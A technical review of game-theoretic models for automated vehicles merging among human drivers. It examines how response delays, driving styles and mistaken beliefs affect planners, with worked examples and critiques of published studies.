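The planner predicts contact only after 0.4 s, when the CAV is already in the lane. If the CAV then accelerates at 2 m/s² without actuation lag, it avoids contact by about 0.8 m.

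The same formula gives a tolerable delay of more than 4 s for the 27.8 m gap in the original merge. Delay therefore matters most in dense traffic, which is also where a CAV most needs other drivers to make room.

### Four ways to model the delay

**The driver's current action is a best response to where the cars were $\tau$ seconds ago.** The planner therefore has to include recent states in its description of the situation. With steps of 0.1 s and a delay of 1 s, that means ten past states as well as the current one. The extra states add little computation if the planner optimises a single trajectory, but they rule out a table of every possible situation like the one Fisac and colleagues use. If three numbers describe each state, eleven states take 33 numbers, and even with only two possible values for each number, the table would have 8.6 billion entries.

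Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, fitted a response of this kind to data from 50 people who met automated vehicles at a junction in a virtual-reality simulator. Their formula predicts how hard a person accelerates or brakes from the positions of both vehicles over a 3 s period that ended 0.5 s earlier. It does not assume that people choose the best response. The 0.5 s delay comes from earlier research rather than from these drivers' data. The formula can represent drivers who respond more slowly than this by giving little weight to the latest positions, but it cannot represent drivers who respond faster.

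**In this version, the driver's action stays fixed for $\tau$ seconds.** The driver then gives a best response. In the car-following model in *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021), the follower likewise keeps the same speed until the reaction time is over. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) uses a similar two-stage split outside driving, in a pursuit game where an attacker tries to reach a target and a defender receives information late. From time $\tau$ on, the players are in an ordinary game without delay. For the earlier stage, the analysis uses the set of positions that the attacker can reach by time $\tau$.

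A planner that uses this method has to store the time when the delay began. If it restarts the count in every cycle, the predicted braking is always $\tau$ seconds away, and the CAV may abandon a maneuver when the other driver was about to make room.

**The delay is random.** Suppose 20% of drivers take 0.5 s, 50% take 1 s, 20% take 1.5 s and 10% take 2 s. A gap of 10.5 m is enough for the average delay of 1.1 s, but 30% of drivers would hit a CAV that entered at that distance. Reducing this to 10% requires a gap of 12.5 m, and reducing it to zero requires 15 m. The probabilities also change during the encounter. If the driver has not braked after 1.2 s, the chance that their delay is 2 s rises from 10% to 33%. A realistic distribution would also have to depend on the situation, for example through an evidence accumulation model.

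The planner calculates a reachable set, which contains every position the other car could reach by a given time within set limits on speed and acceleration. The CAV then chooses a plan that is safe for all of these positions. This worst-case approach covers any response delay, even if the other driver never responds, but it can make the CAV very cautious.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, object that a standard Stackelberg follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own, whereas a real driver sees it at least one time step later. Their follower therefore picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and the leader knows this.

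In the two-by-two merge from the previous section, a driver who yields gets at least 0, and one who holds speed may get −10. The driver therefore yields and the CAV merges, as in the game without delay. This reasoning applies to a careful driver who has seen the CAV but does not yet know what it will do. A driver who responds late because they have not noticed the CAV is more dangerous, since they will hold speed.

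### While the driver cannot respond

Constant replanning weakens a Stackelberg leader's commitment, but the driver's response delay strengthens it. This is because the driver cannot counter the CAV's move for $\tau$ seconds, although the driver also cannot help during that time.

The merge with continuous choices from the previous section shows how much response delay changes the plan. Both players want the gap to be 40 m wide 4 s after the CAV enters. If the driver starts braking after $\tau$ seconds, a deceleration of $d$ widens the gap by $\tfrac{1}{2}d(4-\tau)^2$ metres instead of $8d$. With all other costs unchanged, the results are as follows.

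| Response delay | Share of the missing distance that the driver restores | Lead if the CAV leads (Stackelberg) | Lead if neither leads (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 24 m | 32 m |
| 1 s | 24% | 33.1 m | 34.7 m |
| 2 s | 6% | 35.5 m | 35.8 m |
| 4 s | 0% | 36 m | 36 m |

A response delay of 1 s removes most of the leader's incentive to cut in close. The driver has a quarter less time to brake but restores less than half the distance they would without the delay, because the lost time is early braking, which would have widened the gap for longest.

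In the last row, the delay is as long as the planning horizon. The driver's response falls outside the plan, so it no longer matters who leads, and the game reduces to a fixed forecast of the driver's behavior. This happens with almost any human driver in the short-term planner of Fisac and colleagues, which looks only half a second ahead. The responses it calculates would come too late to matter, so any realistic influence on the driver has to come from the 5 s long-term part.

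The CAV can make the driver's response delay start earlier by indicating or matching the traffic's speed well before it moves over. If the driver notices and is ready to brake when the CAV enters, the gap needed in the first example falls back towards 5 m. However, some drivers will wait to see what the CAV does.

The CAV can also rely on its own acceleration, which doesn't depend on anyone else. If it enters at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs a gap of only 6.25 m to avoid contact with a driver who holds 25 m/s and never brakes. That gap is far too small to be comfortable.

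### Late recognition as a bigger car

Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, model late reactions without specifying a delay time. Their simulated driver decides which lanes other vehicles occupy by drawing a rectangle around each vehicle. The rectangle is 1 to 1.3 times the vehicle's size, depending on how aggressive the driver is. A larger rectangle crosses the lane marking sooner, so the driver recognises an intruding car earlier.

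Enlarging a car's outline does not have the same effect as a response delay. For a car 1.8 m wide, a 30% enlargement adds 0.27 m on each side. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, the driver recognises it 0.54 s earlier, but at 1.5 m/s only 0.18 s earlier. Lengthways, a 4.5 m car gains about 0.7 m at each end, whereas a driver who takes 1 s to respond loses 5 m in the merge above.

Another part of the model does contain a time. A merging driver's payoff for moving over falls by

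$$D + v_r T - d_r$$

where $D$ is the distance needed to change lanes, $v_r$ the speed at which the car behind is catching up and $d_r$ the distance to that car. At 5 m/s, the middle term is $5T$, which looks just like the $5\tau$ in the gap calculation. But $T$ describes the merging driver, and Yoo and Langari make it shorter for aggressive ones. An aggressive merger may accept a smaller gap, but this does not make the driver behind respond any faster.

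In Yoo and Langari's first tests, a car on the slip road at 70 km/h merged into traffic at 80 km/h. In one of the two scenarios, the normal and aggressive drivers merged ahead of the nearest competing car, while the cautious driver slowed down and merged behind the last one. The cars on the main road kept to preset speeds, so nobody's delay could affect the result. In later simulations, a main-road driver could respond, and the researchers measured how much the merge slowed that driver down. They varied only aggressiveness, which also changes the distance the driver looks ahead, the limits on acceleration and $T$, so the effect of late recognition cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes.

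### Changing lanes without relying on a response

*Multi-vehicle Conflict Management under Time Delays* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2022) uses reachable sets to decide whether a CAV can move between two other cars on a motorway. All the cars share their positions and speeds by radio. The CAV must be at least 10 m from each of the others before it changes lanes.

The planner assumes that the car in front will brake at 4 m/s² to 25 m/s and the car behind will accelerate at 2 m/s² to 35 m/s. It then calculates the opportunity set, which contains every combination of time and rear gap at which the CAV would still have enough room. If the set contains at least one combination, the CAV changes lanes. Otherwise, it stays in its lane.

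Two delays shrink the opportunity set. The first is the CAV's own computing time and actuation lag, 0.5 s in the examples, during which it keeps following old commands while the gap closes. The second is communication latency, which makes the current state of the surrounding cars uncertain. If a message is 0.5 s old, the car in front may already be 2 m/s slower than reported and the car behind 1 m/s faster. When the combination of the two delays is too large, the planner cannot guarantee a safe lane change.

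The equations do not include the human response delay. The plan still works if the other drivers respond late or not at all, as long as they stay within the assumed limits.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two cars recorded on Interstate 94 in Michigan. The CAV started level with the tail of the gap, slightly overlapping the rear car and 67 m behind the front one. Under the assumed limits, the space between the two cars could have become too short after about 5.4 s. The CAV had enough room on both sides after 3.6 s, and its opportunity set grew during that time, because the real drivers did not behave as badly as the limits allowed. Replaying recorded cars is a fair test here because the method does not rely on help from them.

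The guarantee fails if the driver in front brakes harder than 4 m/s², which any modern car can do. The method also keeps the CAV in its lane whenever the gap is too short for a guaranteed lane change, even if the driver behind would have been willing to slow down. A game-based planner might take advantage of that willingness, but it would have to account for how long the driver takes to respond.

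### Estimating the delay from recorded traffic

Few game-theoretic driving models give the human driver an explicit delay in seconds, even among those published in 2025 and 2026. Some recent merging models include a delay but are not game-theoretic. For example, drivers in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) follow Newell's car-following model and do not decide whether to yield.

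Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* that earlier games fitted to recorded traffic assume drivers perceive each other without delay. In their game, each driver instead responds to where the other vehicles were $\tau$ seconds ago. Every driver plans a continuous path and speed, weighing progress and comfort against the distance to others. The researchers estimated $\tau$ and nine other parameters separately for each of 819 vehicles recorded at four junctions in Washington, D.C.

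Among the 521 vehicles that had another vehicle nearby, the median estimated delay was 1.31 s, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.59 to 2.26 s. The median is close to Green's 1.25 s for a response to brake lights, but this may be a coincidence. The search allowed any delay from 0 to 3 s, and values picked at random from that range would have almost the same spread, with a median of 1.5 s and the middle half between 0.75 and 2.25 s. In a check on some of the vehicles, changing the delay made no clear difference to the fit for half of them.

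Including the delay reduced the average position error from 0.93 to 0.88 m, a small but statistically significant gain, so the delay does seem to contain some information. However, it did not help predict new drivers. When Khakpour and colleagues gave vehicles the average delay of similar drivers, the error rose from 7.42 to 7.66 m, so they set the delay to zero for all predictions. They suggest that the delay is specific to each driver. Their recordings also contained few close encounters, and a delay is hard to detect when nobody has to respond quickly.

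The same limitation affects their safety results. In 93 simulated conflicts that were much tighter than the recorded ones, 43% ended in a collision with the original settings. Giving more weight to avoiding conflicts and using a stricter rule against contact removed all the collisions. But the simulated drivers had no perception delay, so they could respond to each other's latest positions every time they replanned. It is unclear how many of those conflicts would end in a collision if each driver responded 1.3 s late.

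### Two people merging in a simulator

Aerial recordings show where cars went but not how drivers used the pedals. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) therefore had nine pairs of people merge with each other on a simulated road, which they saw from above. The two people in each pair could not see or hear each other, and each controlled only the acceleration of a car that started at about 10 m/s.

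The cars first drove through a 50 m tunnel, where the participants could watch both cars but not control them. They then had 50 m in which to settle who would go first. In all 11 starting conditions, the cars would collide if neither changed speed. Neither driver had priority, and both were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash. After a collision, they had to wait 20 s. Each pair completed every condition ten times, for a total of 990 trials, and 28 ended in a collision.

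The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. When neither driver had an advantage, each went first almost half the time. In five of the other ten conditions, the driver in the same starting position went first in every trial, across all pairs, and in a sixth there was only one exception. The driver who would reach the merging point slightly ahead usually went first. The faster driver usually went second, because in most conditions the faster car started farther back. According to the fitted model, being 0.8 m/s faster cancelled out a projected lead of about 2.4 m.

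The researchers also measured how long it took until the cars were no longer on a collision course. The fitted model gives about 1.6 s when neither side has an advantage. When the driver who went first has a projected lead of 4 m, the time falls to 0.6 s.

These times are short for people who have to perceive a conflict and respond to it, but the participants had already watched both cars in the tunnel for several seconds. Many accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control, usually in compatible ways, with one speeding up and the other slowing down. This supports the idea that if a CAV makes its movements visible early, the driver's response delay can pass before the CAV merges. Because the participants could see the conflict developing, the experiment does not measure how late a surprised driver would respond.

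Its most important finding for game theory is that drivers then typically chose one level of acceleration and held it until something made them choose another, so graphs of their speed consist of straight lines with sharp corners. A driver who continuously optimised would produce smooth curves, and adding a delay of 1 s to a continuous best response would only shift those curves 1 s later. Siebinga and colleagues therefore advise caution in using games to predict drivers.

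Games can still be useful for prediction without describing how people think. Khakpour and colleagues say they do not claim that drivers solve games. Their game predicted positions slightly better than a version in which each driver ignored the effect of their own actions on others, with an error of 7.45 m compared with 7.78 m.

The experiment was also much simpler than a real merge. Nobody had to steer, and seeing both cars from above made their speeds easier to judge. Each participant met the same opponent 110 times, so they had plenty of chances to learn what the other would do.

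### Replanning only when the risk is too high

In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), the same researchers built a model of these drivers that does not search for an equilibrium. Each simulated driver plans to hold one acceleration for the next 6 s and estimates where the other car could be during that time, using its position, its speed and its acceleration over the last 4 s. From this plan and estimate, the model calculates the probability of a collision, which represents the risk the driver perceives.

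The driver follows the plan until this risk exceeds a personal threshold, then chooses a new acceleration to reduce the risk. If the risk stays below a second, lower threshold for 1.6 s, the driver treats the conflict as over and returns to their preferred speed. The 1.6 s is not a response delay, because it applies only after the danger has passed.

In the model, a driver can respond late to danger without a fixed delay, because they perceive the other car's speed imperfectly and do nothing until the risk crosses the threshold. This process resembles evidence accumulation, and the equation for perceived speed is partly based on it.

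The simulated drivers crashed in 29 of 990 trials, and the real drivers in 28. The average gap at the merging point was 4.8 m for simulated drivers and 4.5 m for real ones. The model also reproduced the straight-line changes in speed and the effect of starting positions on who went first. Differences in speed affected the order less than they did with real drivers. In a few trials, a simulated driver changed their mind just as the other had begun to brake, and came to a complete stop, which no real participant did.

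The agreement is encouraging but not an independent test, because Siebinga and colleagues used the same experiment to build and evaluate the model. They estimated each driver's thresholds from the change in speed during the first second, which makes the match in later gaps more impressive. But they chose ten other parameters by hand and adjusted some to fit the data.

A driver's thresholds would also be hard to estimate in a first encounter. Whether the driver brakes indicates only whether the risk has exceeded their upper threshold, and a single merge provides only one or two such observations. A driver who has not braked may have a high threshold or may not have responded yet.

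## Driving styles and mistaken beliefs about the other driver

A CAV on a slip road has switched on its indicator and is drawing ahead of a human driver in the main lane. One second later, the driver has not slowed down. The driver may be aggressive and unwilling to let the CAV in, may be about to make room but slow to respond, or may see no reason to brake because they expect the CAV to drop back.

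A human driver may not make room for a merging connected automated vehicle (CAV) because of their driving style (they don't want to yield), their response delay (they react late) or a mistaken belief about what the CAV will do. Each case calls for a different plan. If the driver is unwilling to yield, the CAV should merge behind them. If the driver is slow, the CAV can still merge ahead as long as the gap covers the delay. If the driver has misread the CAV, the CAV may only need to make its intention clearer.

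Some models do not distinguish inattentive drivers from aggressive ones. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020), an attentive driver notices a car entering the lane when its nearest front corner reaches a set point, while an inattentive or aggressive driver notices only when roughly the centre of the car gets there. A car 1.8 m wide must move another 0.9 m sideways to reach that position, which takes 1.8 s at 0.5 m/s. One parameter cannot predict how both inattentive and aggressive drivers will respond, because an aggressive driver who has seen the CAV may speed up, whereas an inattentive one will probably brake hard on looking up.

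### What a second without braking reveals

Suppose 90% of drivers will make room if the CAV merges, 5% never yield, and 5% hold their speed because they expect the CAV to drop back. Of those who make room, 20% take 0.5 s to respond, 50% take 1 s, 20% take 1.5 s and 10% take 2 s, as in the previous section.

| Time without slowing | Will make room | Never yields | Expects the CAV to drop back |
|---|---|---|---|
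| 0 s | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Just over 1 s | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Just over 1.5 s | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Just over 2 s | 0% | 50% | 50% |

By waiting, the CAV can rule out drivers who are only slow to respond, but it cannot tell whether a driver is unwilling to yield or mistakenly expects the CAV to drop back. To find out, it has to do something that only a mistaken driver would respond to, such as moving towards the lane marking. This gives the mistaken driver evidence that the CAV is not dropping back, and the driver will brake after another response delay.

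A planner can handle this kind of uncertainty with a Bayesian game, in which each player has a type, such as a driver who yields or one who never does. Players know their own type but only the probabilities of the other player's types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given those probabilities and what the other player's types do.

In the two-by-two merge, let $q$ be the share of drivers who never yield. Merging gives the CAV 3 if the driver yields and −10 otherwise. Waiting is worth 1, because the driver then goes first. Merging pays if

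$$3(1-q) - 10q > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad q < \tfrac{2}{13} \approx 15.4\%$$

If drivers who expect the CAV to drop back count as never yielding, $q$ starts at 10% and the CAV should merge. After just over a second, $q$ is 27% and the CAV should wait, even though the driver is most likely just slow to respond. If moving towards the marking would correct the mistaken drivers, only the 13.5% who never yield still count towards $q$, and merging is again the better choice, but the gap would have to be long enough to allow for a second response delay.

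If a crash counts as −100, the threshold drops to 1.9%, and the CAV should not merge in any of these cases.

### Style as weights, an index or an angle

The most direct way to represent driving style is as weights in the driver's payoff. In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Hang and colleagues (2023) estimated such weights from 79 encounters at a junction in Shanghai. They sorted the drivers into three groups by speed and acceleration, then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best reproduced each group's driving.

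| Group | Weight on progress | Weight on comfort | Weight on safety | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.33 | 1.56 | 3.69 | 6.3 m/s |
| Normal | 8.20 | 1.72 | 5.70 | 3.3 m/s |
| Conservative | 7.79 | 2.10 | 8.44 | 1.3 m/s |

The groups put almost the same weight on progress and differ mainly in the weight they put on safety. The safety weights are hard to interpret because the published formula rewards a short time to collision, presumably through a sign error. The grouping is also doubtful, because the conservative drivers averaged walking pace and some of them may only have been giving way. Driving style is meant to be lasting, which cannot be established from a few seconds of driving at one junction.

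In *Eliminating Uncertainty of Driver's Social Preferences*, Deng, Khajepour and colleagues calculate an aggressiveness index from the driver's current behavior. They predict how far the car behind will travel in the next few seconds and express this as a fraction of the range between the least and the most it could travel. The index is essentially that fraction divided by the time gap, so a driver who is predicted to travel far despite a short gap scores high.

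A late response can raise this index. Suppose a CAV travelling at 20 m/s enters 27.8 m ahead of a driver travelling at 25 m/s, and the driver's predicted distance stays halfway between the extremes. The index rises from 0.45 to 0.55 during the first second, before the driver has responded.

The planner by Deng and colleagues uses the index in a Bayesian game. It had no collisions in 360 simulated lane changes, split equally between cautious, moderate and aggressive drivers. A version that assumed every driver was moderate had collisions in 2.5% of runs with cautious drivers, 6.7% with moderate ones and 10.8% with aggressive ones. Mistaken assumptions about style cannot explain all these collisions, since some happened with moderate drivers. The index may help partly by tracking what the driver is doing at that moment, whatever the reason.

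The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and respond instantly. Aggressive drivers aim for an average time gap of 0.41 s plus a fixed 10 m, or about 20 m at 25 m/s. A real driver who needs a second to respond would cover 25 m before braking.

Social value orientation measures how much a person cares about someone else's payoff compared with their own. It is an angle $\theta$ in the formula

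$$V = \cos\theta \cdot u_{\text{own}} + \sin\theta \cdot u_{\text{other}}$$

where $V$ is what the person tries to maximise. At 0° they care only about themselves, at 45° equally about both, and at 90° only about the other person. At negative angles, they gain from the other's loss. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), a study of a cooperation game, gives the usual bands: competitive below −12.04°, individualistic up to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15° and altruistic above that.

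A driver will give up $c$ to let the CAV gain $g$ if $\tan\theta > c/g$. In the two-by-two merge, the driver loses 2 by going second instead of first and the CAV gains 2, so only drivers above 45° would give way, and many prosocial drivers fall below that. If the driver loses 1 by giving way and the CAV gains 3, the threshold falls to 18.4°, and even some individualists would let it in.

The other person can represent a group of drivers. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models congestion at a bottleneck and applies the sine term to the extra travel-time loss that one more vehicle causes for everybody.

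*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two objections to the angle. First, the angle does not distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. Second, drivers usually cannot see where another car is trying to go, so they can realistically care only about its safety and comfort. The paper proposes measuring concern for oneself and concern for others separately instead.

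An angle is also hard to measure on the road. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) estimates it continuously for drivers and pedestrians from their progress and their speed relative to the average. By such a measure, a driver who brakes late looks selfish. Deng and colleagues add that an earlier planner, which tracked many possible angles for each driver, needs much more computation as the number of vehicles grows. Lin and Tian consider the approach an improvement on games with purely selfish drivers, but also warn that it depends on robust estimates.

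### When cautious drivers slow everyone down

Driving style affects more than the two vehicles in an encounter. Fang and colleagues simulated a crowded junction without traffic lights, where 60% of the vehicles were CAVs and the rest had normal human drivers. Of all vehicles, 22% were slow (below 2.4 m/s). When conservative drivers replaced half of the normal ones (20% of all vehicles), the share of slow vehicles rose to 67%.

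Part of this increase follows from the settings, because the simulated conservative drivers aim for only 1.6 m/s and so count as slow even on an empty road. But they account for at most 20 of the 67 percentage points. The other 47 points come from the remaining 80% of vehicles, about 59% of which must have been slow, so the conservative drivers evidently held up the traffic around them.

Aggressive drivers also increased the share of slow vehicles, although they drive faster themselves. Total travel-time loss differed little between the three mixes, which is hard to reconcile with so many more slow vehicles. Each simulation covered only two minutes of traffic.

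Another test used the mix of driving styles in the researchers' Shanghai data: 46% conservative, 41% normal and 13% aggressive. Replacing all the normal drivers with CAVs reduced total travel-time loss by 42.5%. In one encounter, the CAVs got an aggressive driver to slow down by showing that they would go first. The simulated driver was programmed to calculate a best response, so this does not show that a real one would have given way.

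### What the driver believes

A driver with ordinary payoffs may hold speed because they think the CAV is unlikely to merge. In the two-by-two merge, holding speed is the better choice if the driver thinks the CAV has less than a 3 in 14 (21%) chance of merging. An aggressive driver may hold speed however likely they think the CAV is to merge.

A modeller can build such a belief into the payoffs. The previous example did this for a driver who is certain that the CAV will brake, by assigning a payoff of 2 to holding speed while the CAV merges. This predicts the same action, but a planner that treats the belief as a preference will not predict that the belief will change when the CAV makes its intention clear.

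Level-k reasoning describes beliefs by the number of steps a player thinks ahead. A level-0 player ignores the other player's reasoning, a level-1 player responds optimally to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player responds optimally to a level-1 player. In a merging example, a level-0 CAV might merge and a level-0 driver might hold speed, regardless of what the other does.

| Level | CAV | Human driver |
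|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merges | Holds speed |
| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Merges | Holds speed |

The merge succeeds when the drivers' reasoning levels differ by one. Two level-1 drivers each yield, and two level-2 drivers crash because each expects the other to yield. The level-2 driver looks aggressive but has the same payoffs as the level-1 driver who yields.

Fang and colleagues' planner decides who goes first at a junction by assigning a level to each stream of traffic. It tries every allocation and picks the one that lets vehicles make the most progress. It uses no level above 2, because research suggests that people rarely think further ahead than that.

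In *How Shall I Drive?* (2019), the automated vehicle estimates both the driver's intent and what the driver thinks the automated vehicle intends. Without the second estimate, the planner would in effect assume that the driver already knows the automated vehicle's intent.

### Hypergames

In a hypergame, the players are playing different games and may not know it. Suppose a driver believes that the CAV always prefers to wait, so the driver's best response is to hold speed. The CAV expects the driver to yield, so it merges, and they crash even though both acted rationally given their beliefs. A CAV that understood the driver's version of the game would predict that the driver will hold speed, and would either wait or try to change the driver's belief before merging.

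*Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to one human driver among several CAVs. Each vehicle's style is a set of weights on following its intended path, keeping its speed and avoiding strong acceleration or steering. The driver recognises only the general style of each CAV, such as comfort-oriented, and assumes the typical weights for that style. The CAVs use the driver's assumption to work out what the driver expects them to do, predict how the driver will act on that expectation, and plan around the prediction.

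The driver in this model also keeps to their current trajectory unless another would reduce their cost by at least a certain threshold. A hyper Nash equilibrium is a set of trajectories in which no CAV can gain by changing its own trajectory and the driver could gain no more than this threshold by changing theirs.

The main theorem concerns CAVs that know the driver's true weights. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between any CAV's true weights and the typical weights the driver assumes. If each side plans according to its own version of the game, the result is a hyper Nash equilibrium with a threshold of $L\varepsilon$. In other words, the driver's cost satisfies

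$$J_0(s_0^*) \le \min_{s_0} J_0(s_0) + L\varepsilon$$

where $s_0^*$ is the driver's chosen trajectory and the minimum covers all trajectories that are feasible given what the CAVs really do.

The proof first shows that the CAVs' equilibrium trajectories change only gradually with the CAVs' weights, so a small error in the driver's estimate of those weights causes a small error in the trajectories the driver expects. It then shows that the lowest cost the driver can achieve also changes gradually with the CAVs' trajectories. Together, these results limit how much the driver's mistake can raise their cost. The CAVs predict the driver's behavior correctly, so they can avoid the driver's car.

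The constant $L$ grows with the square root of the number of CAVs, so the theorem allows twice as much loss with four CAVs as with one. Chen and colleagues do not calculate $L$ for a real road, so the theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but not that a driver would consider it small.

The model makes demanding assumptions. It includes only one human driver among the CAVs, whereas most roads in 2026 have at most one CAV among many human drivers. It also assumes that the CAVs know the driver's destination and share their plans by radio, that everyone agrees on the typical weights for each driving style, and that the driver solves a game with several vehicles without any response delay.

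The model also covers only mild mistakes, in which the human driver identifies each CAV's style correctly but gets the details wrong. If a driver expects the CAV to drop back when it is about to merge, the mistake is larger and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

The CAVs can estimate the driver's weights by finding those that make the observed trajectory closest to optimal. In simulated lane changes on a motorway, CAVs that did this and modelled the driver's view always completed the manoeuvre without breaking a constraint. In 1,000 runs where the CAVs did neither, the success rate was low even when their estimate of the driver's weights was nearly right. This suggests that an accurate estimate of a driver's style is not enough if the planner's model of the driver's beliefs is wrong.

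In another simulation, the CAVs updated their estimate of the driver's weights every 1.2 s. The first 1.2 s of driving did not improve the estimate, because any weights would have explained the driving equally well until a vehicle got in the driver's way. Once the vehicles began to interact, the error in the estimated weights fell below 4%. However, the estimate had a good starting point because the CAVs already knew the driver's general style, and the simulated driver behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

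### Estimating style during an encounter

In the quantal response model, a driver may also fail to slow by mistake, even though yielding would give them a higher payoff. At $\beta = 0.1$, a driver with ordinary payoffs fails to yield a quarter of the time, and a driver who gets 2 from holding speed fails to yield 52% of the time, so a single failure to yield is weak evidence of driving style.

A planner can easily overestimate that evidence. If it updates every 0.1 s and treats each update as a new decision, it counts one second at a steady speed as ten decisions to hold speed. Its estimated probability that the driver is unwilling then rises from 5% to 99%. But a driver with a response delay of 1.5 s has not had time to make even one decision in that second. An estimator that leaves out response delay will therefore assign a high probability of aggressiveness to drivers who are only slow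 to respond.

A planner can misjudge a driver's style in either direction. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) represents style as a number between 0 and 1, the weight the driver gives to progress over comfort. The planner's estimate starts at 0.5. If the planner predicts that the driver will accelerate and the driver does not, it lowers the upper limit for this number. If it predicts that the driver will yield and the driver accelerates, it raises the lower limit.

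This rule changes nothing when the planner predicts yielding and the driver holds a steady speed. When the planner predicts acceleration, the rule treats the same steady speed as a sign of caution. An aggressive driver who is slow to accelerate, or is already going as fast as they want, therefore looks cautious. The method also assumes that a driver's style never changes, so it has no other way to explain a late reaction.

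Liu and colleagues' planner is based on evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. The theory describes a population over many encounters, so it is only an analogy for two drivers who meet once. In a simulated merge, the automated vehicle accelerated to test the driver behind the gap. About half a second later, that driver accelerated to close the gap. The automated vehicle raised its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness and merged ahead of a more cautious driver farther back. The planner had no collisions in 100 runs, but one of the three planners they compared it with also had none.

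Testing the driver in this way is a form of active learning, which Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) combine with step-by-step reasoning like level-k in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*. Their planner chooses actions partly to learn about the driver's state of mind. In a driving simulator, it changed lanes in dense traffic in real time and was less hesitant than an existing lane-change algorithm.

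*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), another version of the study by Khakpour and colleagues, concludes that its recordings, which contain few close encounters, cannot be used to determine the drivers' response delay or the weight they put on avoiding conflicts. A planner would want to know both when another driver has not slowed after a second. The study recommends choosing the conflict weight to meet safety and comfort targets instead of estimating it from such recordings.

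### An adaptive potential game

The methods described so far estimate one driver at a time. The method in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) coordinates all the vehicles at a junction while updating its estimate of each human driver's style. It uses potential games, in which a single function, called the potential, rises whenever any player changes its action to its own advantage. When the potential is at its maximum, no player can gain by changing its action alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

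The two-by-two merge happens to be a potential game. Its potential is:

| | Human yields | Human holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **CAV merges** | 3 | −8 |
| **CAV waits** | 0 | 3 |

When only one player changes its action, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. For example, if the CAV switches from waiting to merging while the driver yields, its payoff and the potential both rise from 0 to 3.

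In the junction game, vehicle $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ for its own progress and comfort, and a reward $g_{ij}$ for keeping clear of each other vehicle $j$. The second reward is the difference between the times at which the two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross. A car 30 m away at 10 m/s and another 20 m away at 5 m/s would arrive after 3 s and 4 s, so $g_{ij}$ is 1 s. Leaving out the sum over future time steps, the potential is

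$$S = \sum_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}$$

When one vehicle changes its action, only its own reward and the rewards it shares with others change. These are exactly the terms in its payoff, so the potential $S$ changes by the same amount. A planner can therefore maximise $S$ for the whole junction and find a plan that no driver would gain by abandoning alone.

The method then adds two sets of weights. The first set measures how much each vehicle matters at the moment, using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result according to each member's contribution. For $n$ vehicles, it is

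$$\varphi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[S(C \cup \{i\}) - S(C)\right]$$

where $C$ runs over every group of vehicles that does not include $i$. This is the vehicle's average contribution if the vehicles join one by one in random order. Suppose vehicle A alone is worth 4, B alone 2 and both together 10. A contributes 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 6, and B's is 4. A vehicle in the middle of the junction receives a high weight, and one that is leaving receives a weight close to zero. Twelve vehicles form 4,096 possible groups, so the planner can treat similar vehicles as one to save time.

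The second set describes driving style. Each vehicle's payoff becomes

$$u_i = \alpha_i r_i + \beta_i \sum_{j} g_{ij}$$

where a high $\alpha_i$ means that the driver cares more about their own progress, and a high $\beta_i$ that they are more sensitive to conflicts. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in quantal response. In each cycle, the planner calculates the best action for every vehicle, including the HDVs. The CAVs carry out theirs. The planner compares what each human driver does with what it had calculated, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

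In one simulated case, a human driver kept accelerating towards a CAV that was already in the junction. The two vehicles collided when the planner used fixed weights. When it updated the weights, it inferred that the driver put more weight on progress and slowed two CAVs to let the driver through. The planner would probably respond the same way to a driver who was just late to brake. That error is usually safe, but people may learn to exploit a system that gives way to anyone who looks aggressive.

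### Two gaps in the theory

Fang and colleagues argue that if the vehicles improve their actions one at a time, they reach the highest possible potential. Their proof shows only that the end point has a higher potential than the earlier points on the same path. In the table above, suppose the CAV is running out of slip road, so going first is worth 5 to it. Suppose also that the driver's penalty for a crash is 12 instead of 10. The potential in the upper left cell rises to 5, and the potentials in the other cells stay the same.

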